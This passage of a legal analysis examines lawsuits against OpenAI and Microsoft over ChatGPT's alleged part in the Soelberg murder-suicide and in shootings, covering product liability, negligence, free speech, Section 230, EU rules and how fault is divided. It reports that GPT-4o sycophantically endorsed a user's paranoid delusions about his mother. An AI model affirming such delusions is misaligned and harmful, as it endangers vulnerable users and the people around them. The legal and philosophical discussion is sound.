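A chief executive is not liable for everything his company does wrong, so the estate has to show that Altman took part in the wrongdoing himself. It therefore alleges that he personally overrode the safety team. It also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

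The Adams estate wants damages, punitive damages and an order making OpenAI install safeguards. Its legal claims are the same as those in a separate suit by Soelberg's estate, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Besides defective design, failure to warn and negligence, they include wrongful death, which covers the heirs' losses, and a survival action, the claim the victim could have brought if she had lived. In California, punitive damages generally come through the survival action. The estates also rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs obtain court orders but not damages. That may be the Adams estate's weakest claim, because the plaintiff must have lost money or property through the unfair practice, and Adams never used ChatGPT.

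A year after the estate sued, the case is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with 11 other suits and paused them all until a coordinating judge could take over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the estate opposed it (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). Many of the suits are about suicide, but Schulman's rulings on questions they share with the Adams case could settle much of it before anyone hears evidence about Soelberg.

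Soelberg's estate sued in federal court on 29 December 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the estate's case is mainly about his suicide, while the Adams case is about the killing. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the two cases overlapped, and he refused in April 2026. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

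### Two tests for a defective design

California has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff needs to satisfy only one. Both come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a man hurt operating a loader on sloping ground.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, rely on this test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Jurors would probably find it persuasive in the Adams case too, because ordinary consumers wouldn't expect a writing and research assistant to tell a man that his mother is protecting a surveillance device.

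But a judge may not let them use this test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to products whose minimum safety people can judge from everyday experience. Anyone can say that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but it takes an engineer to judge whether a wheel should stay attached in a particular collision. ChatGPT had been available for less than three years when Adams died. Most people had learned that it could get facts wrong, but few had considered how safe it should be for someone losing touch with reality.

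The risk-benefit test suits the estate better. The estate would first have to show that the design helped to cause Adams's death. OpenAI would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Defendants don't usually bear this burden, and placing it on OpenAI helps the estate because OpenAI has most of the evidence. Jurors would consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the chatbot.

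The harm was extremely severe but very rare. OpenAI said in August 2025 that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many liked its warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic, some users complained that the new model had lost its personality, and Altman promised to bring some of it back. The estate can reply that a chatbot can be kind to a frightened man without agreeing that his printer is spying on him. OpenAI would then have to defend the instruction about false premises, not just the general appeal of a friendly assistant.

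GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, four days after the killing. In California state courts, a plaintiff in a strict-liability case can use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but not to prove negligence. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence for both purposes, unless the defendant disputes that the improvement was feasible. The Adams estate, suing in state court, may therefore be able to tell its jury about GPT-5 when Soelberg's estate, suing in federal court over the same conversations, cannot.

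### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because it came without a warning. The estate has to show that OpenAI knew of the danger or could have learned of it from the best scientific knowledge of the time, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that the lack of a warning contributed to the death. To prove *negligent* failure to warn, it has to show that a reasonable company would have given the warning.

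ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. The notice is useful to someone checking a date, but no one would learn from it that months of conversation might strengthen a paranoid belief.

It is harder to say who would have acted on a better warning. Adams did not use ChatGPT, so she would not have seen a warning on the screen. Soelberg had asked the chatbot whether he was deluded and accepted its answer, and by the summer of 2025 he might well have taken a warning from OpenAI as part of the plot. A warning could have helped more in October 2024, when he began posting about AI, or if it had reached his friends. The design claim avoids this problem, because a safer chatbot would protect people whether or not the user heeded a warning.

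Judge Seeborg also pointed out that what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about the danger Soelberg posed to himself may differ from what it knew about the danger he posed to his mother. If the company's records are mostly about suicide, Soelberg's estate could have a stronger failure-to-warn claim than his mother's estate.

### Victims who never used the product

Since 1969, bystanders in California have been able to sue the maker of a defective product. In *Elmore v. American Motors*, a drive shaft allegedly came loose from a nearly new car, which swerved into another one. The state's Supreme Court allowed the people in the second car to sue, and said that bystanders, if anything, deserve more protection than buyers, because a buyer can at least inspect the product or choose a different one. Like the people in the second car, Adams had no such choice.

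*Elmore* allows Adams's estate to sue, but the estate has to prove a much less obvious chain of causes than in that case. The defective car in *Elmore* struck the bystanders itself, whereas Adams was killed by a person whom the product had allegedly persuaded.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI has argued in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service. If Judge Schulman agrees, strict liability will not apply and the families will have to prove negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* points out that courts have usually treated software as a service. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected product liability claims against social media companies on similar grounds in *Social Media Cases* (2023), but she allowed a negligence claim to continue. Schulman does not have to follow her ruling, because both are trial judges.

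A federal judge in the parallel social media litigation considered the platforms one feature at a time and let some product claims proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes this approach as asking whether a feature works like a traditional component, safety mechanism or control system. A court taking the same approach to GPT-4o would look separately at features such as its memory and any safeguards meant to stop it from endorsing delusions.

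This seems more sensible than classifying ChatGPT as a whole, because ChatGPT resembles both a product and a service. Like customers of a service, users connect to it over the internet and own nothing, and some pay a monthly subscription. But a service usually involves somebody attending to the customer, and nobody at OpenAI was attending to Soelberg. The company built one model and distributed it to hundreds of millions of people, which is much more like manufacturing.

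Chambers notes that defendants who eventually win on the law may first have to hand over evidence about their design decisions and internal testing. OpenAI could therefore win this argument and still have to give the estate evidence that it also wants for its negligence claim.

### Negligence and foreseeability

To prove negligence, the estate has to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm Adams (a duty of care), that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused her death. In California everyone owes this duty for their own conduct, but there is generally no duty to control other people's conduct. OpenAI will therefore probably describe the case as a failure to stop Soelberg, while the estate describes it as something OpenAI's own product did to him.

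The best California precedent for the estate is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The station argued that it was not responsible for the teenagers' driving, but the court held that it had created a foreseeable risk and was liable to the dead man's family, whether or not he had heard the broadcast.

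*James v. Meow Media* (2002) supports OpenAI. A federal appeals court dismissed claims against video-game makers and others after a 14-year-old in Kentucky shot dead three classmates, holding that the companies could not have foreseen such an extreme reaction from one player out of so many. OpenAI could make the same argument about one user in 700 million. But the games were the same for every player and gave their makers no sign of who was becoming dangerous, whereas ChatGPT was responding to what Soelberg had told it about his own mother.

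The estate's law firm, Edelson PC, has tried a different theory for the woman who says ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. The first claim in its *Complaint* (2026) is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to a person who you know, or should know, will use it dangerously, such as lending a car to a drunk. This theory fits best if the company had a specific warning and kept serving the user anyway. OpenAI said it first learned of the situation on 8 April 2026, the day before she sued, and suspended the man's account that day. Her lawyer says the company had refused to suspend it for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that a judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs. The Adams estate had not obtained Soelberg's full logs when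 it sued.

### The Florida State University suits

Foreseeability is also a main issue in the civil suits over the Florida State University shooting, which concern alleged help with an attack more than delusion. The plaintiffs include a woman whose husband died and Reese Gourley, a survivor named in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026). Gourley sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

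OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped it, Law360 reported. Florida's rule on duty is fairly generous to plaintiffs. Since 1992 its courts have held that a defendant owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, even if it could not have predicted exactly how the injury would happen. Questions like the ones Phoenix Ikner allegedly asked, about media attention and numbers of victims, at least suggest such a risk.

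The result may affect the Adams case more if OpenAI wins. If a court decides that the company could not have foreseen violence from a user who asked about school shootings, the Adams estate will find it hard to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen it from Soelberg, who asked about receipts. If the court decides that OpenAI could have foreseen the shooting, the company can still point out that Soelberg's public chats contain no plan to hurt anyone. The estate would then have to argue that violence is foreseeable when a user is severely paranoid about a relative in the same house.

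OpenAI would find it hardest to argue that it could not have foreseen violence in the suits over the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of the victims allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). They blame OpenAI for not reporting her and claim that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge her or direct her to help.

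### Free speech

OpenAI's most far-reaching defence is that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT produces. In October, the widow suing over the Florida State shooting told the court that the company cannot rely on this defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defence could apply to civil claims because an award of damages can discourage speech as effectively as a fine.

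Courts have often refused to hold publishers liable for what readers did with their work. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, picked and ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be different.

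The main exception is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry, hired by Mildred Horn's former husband, followed many of its instructions when he killed Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. The appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, because *Brandenburg*'s protection for advocating violence did not apply to detailed instructions that a publisher intended criminals to use. Paladin later settled.

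Plaintiffs suing OpenAI are unlikely to get the concession that helped the relatives in *Rice*. To obtain an early ruling on free speech, Paladin agreed that the court should assume it knew and intended that murderers would use the book. The court said that merely foreseeing misuse might not be enough to make a publisher liable. The Florida State plaintiffs can argue that advice about ammunition and crowds resembles *Hit Man*, but OpenAI denies having wanted any such use. *Rice* helps the Adams estate even less, because the published chats contain no instructions for killing.

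The estate will rely more on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a companion chatbot on the app Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech *at that stage*, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) therefore overstates the ruling.

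Conway also allowed claims against Google, which had allegedly supplied technology for the app. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) says such rulings suggest that product liability can extend beyond the company whose name is on the chatbot, which would help the Adams estate's case against Microsoft. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning before the case ended, and her decision does not bind judges in California. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others brought against it by families of teenagers.

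Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas works well for some defects. Garcia complained, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages, and fixing that would not change what the chatbot wrote. But the Adams estate's main complaint is that ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg, and the only way to fix that is to change what it writes. OpenAI can reasonably argue that sycophancy is just a pattern in ChatGPT's words.

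The estate's best reply is that nobody at OpenAI had an opinion about Suzanne Adams. A publisher prints a book because of what is in it, whereas OpenAI chose a training method, and the chatbot produced the accusation about the printer months later without anyone at the company reading or intending it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Barrett similarly questioned whether a company expresses anything when it leaves decisions to an AI.

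But users have free-speech rights of their own. A law that made companies pay whenever a chatbot agreed with something false and someone got hurt would affect novelists, religious believers and people with good reason to suspect a relative. Courts could reduce that risk by limiting liability to features that make a chatbot endorse obviously delusional beliefs, though deciding which beliefs qualify would not be easy.

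### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, has protected American internet companies from many lawsuits. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a man posts on Facebook that his neighbour is a murderer, the neighbour can sue him but not Facebook.

ChatGPT's replies do not fit this description well, because no other person supplied them. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information. OpenAI's model wrote that Adams's anger was like that of someone protecting a surveillance asset, so OpenAI seems at least partly responsible for creating that sentence. During argument in a 2023 case about YouTube, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would not be protected. Ron Wyden and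 Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

A developer could respond that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user provided the delusion. This would be a fair point if ChatGPT had only tidied up Soelberg's own account of the printer. But a company loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, under a test that the federal appeals court for California adopted in 2008. ChatGPT allegedly added a good deal of its own, including the claim that there was a demon in a restaurant receipt.

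The immunity may also not apply to claims about design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. The same appeals court allowed the suit because it concerned a feature Snap had built, not anyone's posts. The Supreme Court has not decided how Section 230 applies to chatbots.

### Terms of use

Another defence is that the user broke the rules. In its answer to the Raine family's suit in November 2025, OpenAI pointed out that its terms bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, prohibit users from getting around its safeguards, and require them to accept that they use it at their own risk.

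The terms do not bind Adams, who never agreed to them. They are also a weak defense against Soelberg's estate, because California courts generally refuse to let manufacturers use a contract to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers. A manufacturer can avoid liability if someone misused its product in a way it could not have foreseen, but a chatbot's developer can foresee that users will ask it whether people are watching them. It is also unclear which rule Soelberg broke in the conversations he published. If a user behaved unreasonably, a jury can take that into account when it divides the damages.

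### The new European rules

Some of these disputes would not arise under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Anyone harmed can claim, even if they never bought or used the product. Harm includes death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, so a user who developed psychosis could claim without having hurt himself or anyone else.

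A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms of use or reduce it because a third party, such as a violent son, also contributed to the harm.

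European developers and their American competitors could still argue that a chatbot's false accusation is just bad information. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, which reflects a 2021 decision of the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, and the court held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The claimant would answer, as in California, that the defect is in the software that keeps producing false accusations.

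The directive applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it could not cover GPT-4o as Soelberg used it. A model released after that date should qualify, and a substantial update to an old one may count as a new product. If a country misses the deadline, its residents generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. They have to rely on existing national law, which follows a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

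England also still uses rules based on the 1985 directive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which probably excludes a chatbot used through a website, although the Law Commission began reviewing the Act in 2025. An English family in the position of Adams's heirs would have to rely mainly on negligence. English courts rarely hold one person liable for another's deliberate violence, but they can make an exception for a defendant who created the danger.

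## The view that responsibility is shared, and how courts divide it

If a jury finds OpenAI liable for Suzanne Adams's death, it will probably also have to decide how much of the fault was her son's. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985) that a person can be fully responsible for a death without being solely responsible for it, because another person's wrongdoing is not an excuse. On his view, if two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death. Blaming the company therefore does not have to reduce the killer's blame, though many people assume that each death carries a fixed amount of blame to divide.

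In a second example, the victim is unusually hardy and it takes both assassins' bullets to kill him. The chatbot cases are probably closer to this example than to the first, because ChatGPT's replies would not have led most people to kill anyone, and Soelberg might not have killed his mother without them. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener explains in *AI and Responsibility* that whether needing both bullets makes each assassin less responsible depends on what causation is. If causing a death means supplying the force that produces it, each assassin is less responsible, because neither supplied enough. If it means making a difference to whether the death happens, each is *more* responsible, because the man would have lived if either had stayed at home. On both accounts, each assassin partly caused the whole death rather than causing part of it.

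If Zimmerman is right, whether the user is fully to blame or too ill to be blamed does not settle whether the developer is to blame. The same fact may bear on both, which can make blame seem to pass from one to the other. Obvious psychosis, for example, reduces the user's blame and gives anyone who can see it a reason to take more care. But if the user was psychotic and nobody at the company could reasonably have known or prevented what happened, there may be very little blame for anyone.

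### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn will produce more and more cases in which no one can fairly be held responsible. He reasoned that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for faults in its construction and the operator for how it is used. A machine that changes its own behaviour as it learns may be outside the control of both.

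One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. Another is a robot pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and runs into a child. The manufacturers could not have predicted either event, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines, so it had to find a way to deal with harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed.

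Adams's death is easy to describe in this way because no engineer wrote the sentence about a surveillance asset, Soelberg may have been too ill to blame, and blaming software makes little sense. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that people have brought the gap into a much more intimate part of life by using chatbots as personal counsellors. It adds that American law has no single way to deal with the harm and relies instead on product liability, consumer protection and a patchwork of state rules.

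But ChatGPT is not much like the lift, because it did most of its learning before release, when OpenAI could still test it. Its memory feature changes what the model reads about a user but does not retrain it. OpenAI can also withdraw updates, as it did in April 2025 with one that flattered people too much. Matthias anticipated part of this reply, and answered that knowing how often a machine goes wrong does not settle who is responsible for a particular error. That seems too generous to manufacturers. If a car maker knows that one brake in 10,000 will fail, most people would blame it for selling the cars, even though it cannot say which brake will fail.

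Matthias also concedes, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly advertising its dangers. Applied to chatbots, that concession covers much of what the families are complaining about.

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies to Matthias into those that deny there is a gap, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a serious problem. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some gaps, because a machine could spare people from choices in which every option wrongs somebody. That might be a good reason to let software allocate scarce hospital beds, but it has little to do with Soelberg, since nobody at OpenAI faced such a choice about whether to tell him that his mother was spying on him.

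Kiener denies that there is a gap and thinks the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. By "responsible" he means *answerable*, which is weaker than being to blame. On his account, people have to answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to say that the death had nothing to do with him.

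By this standard, if ChatGPT contributed to the killing, many of the people who designed, tested and released it owe Adams's relatives an account of what they did. OpenAI would then also need to justify refusing to give her estate the full chat history, whatever a jury later decides about fault. But Kiener has not really refuted Matthias about blame, because everyone who owes an explanation for a death could have a good one.

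### Dividing the damages

A family that has lost $10 million should not collect it twice just because two parties were at fault, so the damages have a fixed total even if the blame does not. American courts use comparative fault, in which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame and the court divides the damages accordingly.

In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), Justice Chin traced the history of California's present rule. Until 1975, people whose own carelessness contributed to their injuries generally recovered nothing from a negligent defendant. The state's Supreme Court then decided to reduce their damages by their percentage of fault instead, and in 1978 it extended this approach to strict product liability. It kept the rule that any defendant at fault could be required to pay all of the victim's damages, even if others were more to blame. That protected victims when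 one wrongdoer had no money, but it could be very hard on a defendant who was only slightly at fault.

In 1986 California's voters adopted a compromise, now *Civil Code section 1431.2*. Defendants still owe jointly for economic losses, which have a verifiable price, such as medical bills, burial costs and lost earnings. The victim can collect the full amount of these losses from any defendant. For non-economic losses, such as pain, grief and the loss of someone's company, each defendant owes only its own percentage.

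In a hypothetical case, Tom thinks his aunt is poisoning him and kills her in California after a chatbot has agreed with him for weeks. Her children sue. The jury puts their economic loss at $2 million and their non-economic loss at $8 million. It assigns 60 per cent of the fault to Tom, 30 per cent to the chatbot's developer and 10 per cent to a clinic that ignored warnings about him.

| Party | Share of fault | Economic loss it may have to pay | Non-economic loss it may have to pay | Most it may have to pay |
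|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 60% | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| Developer | 30% | $2 million | $2.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Clinic | 10% | $2 million | $0.8 million | $2.8 million |

Tom owes everything because he killed deliberately, an exception the court explained in *B.B.* The developer owes all of the economic loss plus 30 per cent of $8 million. The children can collect the economic loss only once, so the totals in the last column overlap. If Tom has no money, the children will get $5.2 million from the developer and the clinic and lose the other $4.8 million. The developer can ask Tom and the clinic to reimburse it for their shares of the economic loss, but it will probably never collect Tom's $1.2 million.

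The exact percentage matters only for the non-economic loss, where each point is worth $80,000 to the developer. If the jury had put its fault at 10 per cent, it would still owe the full $2 million of economic loss. This could be important in the Adams case. She was 83, so her heirs' economic losses may be fairly small, and most of OpenAI's bill would then depend on the percentage. (Adams died in Connecticut, so the parties may also argue about which state's rules apply.)

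English law is harsher on a solvent defendant. Everyone liable for the same damage owes the full amount, and a defendant who pays can then claim a contribution from the others. Tom's aunt's children could collect the whole $10 million from the developer, which would then have to seek Tom's share from him. They would first have to prove that the developer was liable, which is harder in England.

### Deliberate killers and careless companies

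*B.B.* concerned Darren Burley, who died after Los Angeles sheriff's deputies pinned him face down on the road in 2012. The jury found that one deputy, David Aviles, had committed battery by using unreasonable force. It assigned 20 per cent of the responsibility to Aviles, 40 per cent to Burley and the rest to the other deputies. The California Supreme Court held that Aviles still owed all $8 million of the non-economic damages, because battery is an intentional wrong and people who commit intentional wrongs cannot reduce the damages they owe by citing someone else's carelessness.

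A careless defendant *can* point to someone else's intentional wrong to reduce what it owes. The case that most resembles the developer's position is *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991). A man attacked Allen Weidenfeller in a bar's car park, and Weidenfeller sued the bar over its poor lighting and lack of security. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, the jury found $122,500 in economic loss and $250,000 in non-economic loss, and put 75 per cent of the fault on the attacker, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on Weidenfeller. The bar owed 95 per cent of the economic loss, which included the attacker's share, but only its own 20 per cent of the non-economic loss. The California Court of Appeal upheld the total of $166,375. According to Midpage's summary of the later case *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles*, the ruling on Aviles left this rule for careless defendants in place.

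Weidenfeller had a reasonable complaint. Guards are meant to stop attacks, so it is odd for a bar that should have had them to pay less because the attacker shares the blame. The same argument applies to a company whose chatbot lacked a safeguard against affirming paranoid beliefs, if the safeguard's purpose is partly to prevent violence. Florida's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1997, after a gunman shot a man in a shop's car park, and refused to let the negligent businesses share the blame with the gunman. The legislature reversed this for property owners in 2023, but nobody is suing OpenAI as a property owner. In the Florida State University suits, the company may therefore be less able than it would be in California to reduce the damages it owes by blaming the gunman.

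Jurors who can divide fault between an attacker and a careless party don't always put most of it on the attacker. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, a jury assigned 32 per cent of the fault to the terrorists and 68 per cent to the Port Authority, which owned the building and had ignored advice about its car park. New York's highest court later threw out the case because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, but the verdict still shows how hard it is to predict how a jury will weigh malice against carelessness.

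Dividing responsibility may be harder still when the killer is insane. California holds people of "unsound mind" liable for the harm they do, so a jury can assign a share of responsibility to someone a criminal court would acquit. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* (2017), a model jury instruction, requires the percentages to total 100 but gives jurors no formula for setting them. Jurors who pity the killer and want to lower his percentage have to raise somebody else's. The developer could therefore pay more because the killer was ill, even if it had no way of knowing that he was.

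In California, juries divide fault among everyone who contributed to the harm, including people nobody has sued, provided that the defendant proves they were at fault. OpenAI can therefore ask the Adams jury to put most of the responsibility on Soelberg, even though his mother's estate has not sued his estate. The jury instruction defines a "person" as an individual or a business, so the jury cannot assign a share of fault to ChatGPT itself.

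Another exception applies in strict product liability, where companies that helped to supply the same defective product cannot reduce what they owe the victim by blaming each other. If there had been no clinic in Tom's case, and two companies with 30 and 10 per cent of the fault had supplied the chatbot, each would owe all of the economic loss and 40 per cent of the non-economic loss, or $5.2 million. The estate may want to use this rule against OpenAI and Microsoft, but it would have to show that Microsoft was part of the chain that supplied ChatGPT. Both companies could still blame Soelberg, because he did not supply the product.

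### Whether the killer's side can recover

Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, is the plaintiff in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the federal suit mainly about his suicide. Her complaint alleges that the deaths would not have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT. It also says the chatbot built a delusional world that he "was more than ready to believe", as quoted by Courthouse News. That phrase fits the claim that OpenAI should have protected vulnerable users, but OpenAI will probably quote it too, because it suggests that much of the cause was present before ChatGPT was involved.

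In April 2026, Judge Seeborg let the suit continue alongside the state case and rejected OpenAI's suggestion that the two were an attempt to get paid twice for the same events, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether a killer's estate can recover. If it can, Soelberg's own fault would reduce the award directly. If his estate proved losses of the same size as in Tom's case and the jury used the same percentages, the court would take his 60 per cent off the economic loss, leaving $800,000. With $2.4 million for non-economic loss, the developer would owe $3.2 million, compared with $4.4 million to an innocent victim's family.

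A California statute also bars people from suing in negligence over injuries caused by their own felony, but only if they have been convicted, and Soelberg was never convicted of anything over the killing. OpenAI may argue on other grounds that it would be wrong to pay a killer's estate, though that argument will be easier to make about losses from the killing than about the suicide.

Many people will find the claim offensive even in that form. The best argument for allowing it is that the money would not go to Soelberg, and that a company that helped drive a sick man to suicide wronged him, whatever he did to someone else. On Zimmerman's view, one can consistently hold that Soelberg was responsible for his mother's death and that OpenAI was partly responsible for both deaths.

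### The English bar on claims by killers

English courts are much less willing to allow such a claim. Ecila Henderson stabbed her mother to death in 2010 while she was psychotic. Dorset Healthcare, the NHS trust responsible for her care, admitted that it was negligent not to return her to hospital and that doing so would have prevented the killing. Henderson pleaded guilty to manslaughter by reason of diminished responsibility, then sued the trust for losses including her liberty and the inheritance she had forfeited by killing her mother. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim under the defence of illegality, which stops people from using the courts to profit from their own serious wrongdoing or to pass on its consequences.

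Henderson had a criminal conviction, which left open what would happen to someone a jury had acquitted as insane. The UK Supreme Court answered that question in January 2026 in *Lewis-Ranwell (Respondent) v G4S Health Services (UK) Ltd and others (Appellants)* (2026). Alexander Lewis-Ranwell, who has schizophrenia, killed three elderly men in their homes in Devon in February 2019 because he believed they were paedophiles. In the days before, police had arrested him twice, the second time for attacking another elderly man. He was violent and plainly unwell in custody. Mental health staff saw him and discussed a formal assessment, but nobody arranged one, and police released him on bail both times.

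A jury found him not guilty of murder by reason of insanity. He sued the police, the NHS trust, the county council and G4S, the private company that provided medical services to people in custody. He claimed that with proper care he would have been in hospital and the men would still be alive. He wanted compensation for his detention and other losses, and for the defendants to cover any damages he might owe the men's families.

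The University of Kent's *Acquitted but Denied* explains that both lower courts let the claim proceed because they thought the claimant's lack of criminal responsibility was decisive. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the difference between insanity and diminished responsibility is one of degree, and that an insane killer has still broken the most basic moral rule. It also reasoned that it would be inconsistent for one court to detain a man to protect the public and another to compensate him for that detention.

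That last argument is persuasive about the detention. The court's argument from deterrence is weaker, since a man who does not know that he is doing wrong will hardly be thinking about a future lawsuit, and the judges claimed only that there may be some deterrent effect. The result also divides responsibility much less finely than California's percentages do, since Dorset Healthcare owed Henderson nothing even though it had admitted its negligence.

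An English court would probably apply the same rule to a claim against a chatbot's developer, because the rule depends mainly on what the claimant did. The claimant's best chance would be at the final stage of the test, where the court asks whether refusing the claim is proportionate. He could argue that a company whose product helped to create his delusion is in a worse position than a clinic that failed to treat one. That difference is real, but it doesn't remove the inconsistency that troubled the judges. A claim over a user's suicide might survive if the estate could separate the suicide from the killing, but that would be difficult where the suicide followed immediately, as it did in Soelberg's case.

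The defence applies only to claims by the wrongdoer's side. It would not stop the victims' families from suing, though they would have to show that the defendant owed *them* a duty of care.

### Clinicians, police and relatives

Lewis-Ranwell's case shows why people also blame clinicians and the police. The authorities had him in custody twice, could see that he was ill and had the power to arrange an assessment. No court has decided whether the health bodies were negligent, because the Supreme Court ended the claim against them under the illegality defence. The judges thought inquests and public inquiries were better places to find out.

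Clinicians have only a limited legal duty to a patient's victims. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a student had told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and then killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists may have to protect someone a patient threatens. The state's legislature later limited this duty to serious threats, made to the therapist, against a victim the therapist can reasonably identify. English courts have been more reluctant to recognise any duty to a patient's victims. Soelberg's public chats contain no threat against his mother, so even a therapist who had read them all might not have had a legal duty to warn her. A patient who confides in a chatbot that always agrees with him may also tell his therapist less.

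The police in Greenwich had known Soelberg for years and had arrested him for drink-driving six months before the killing. This is weak evidence that they were at fault. An officer who arrests a drunk driver has no particular reason to ask about delusions, and American and English law rarely make the police liable for failing to prevent a crime by someone else. The case against them would be much stronger if they had seen him in the state Lewis-Ranwell was in.

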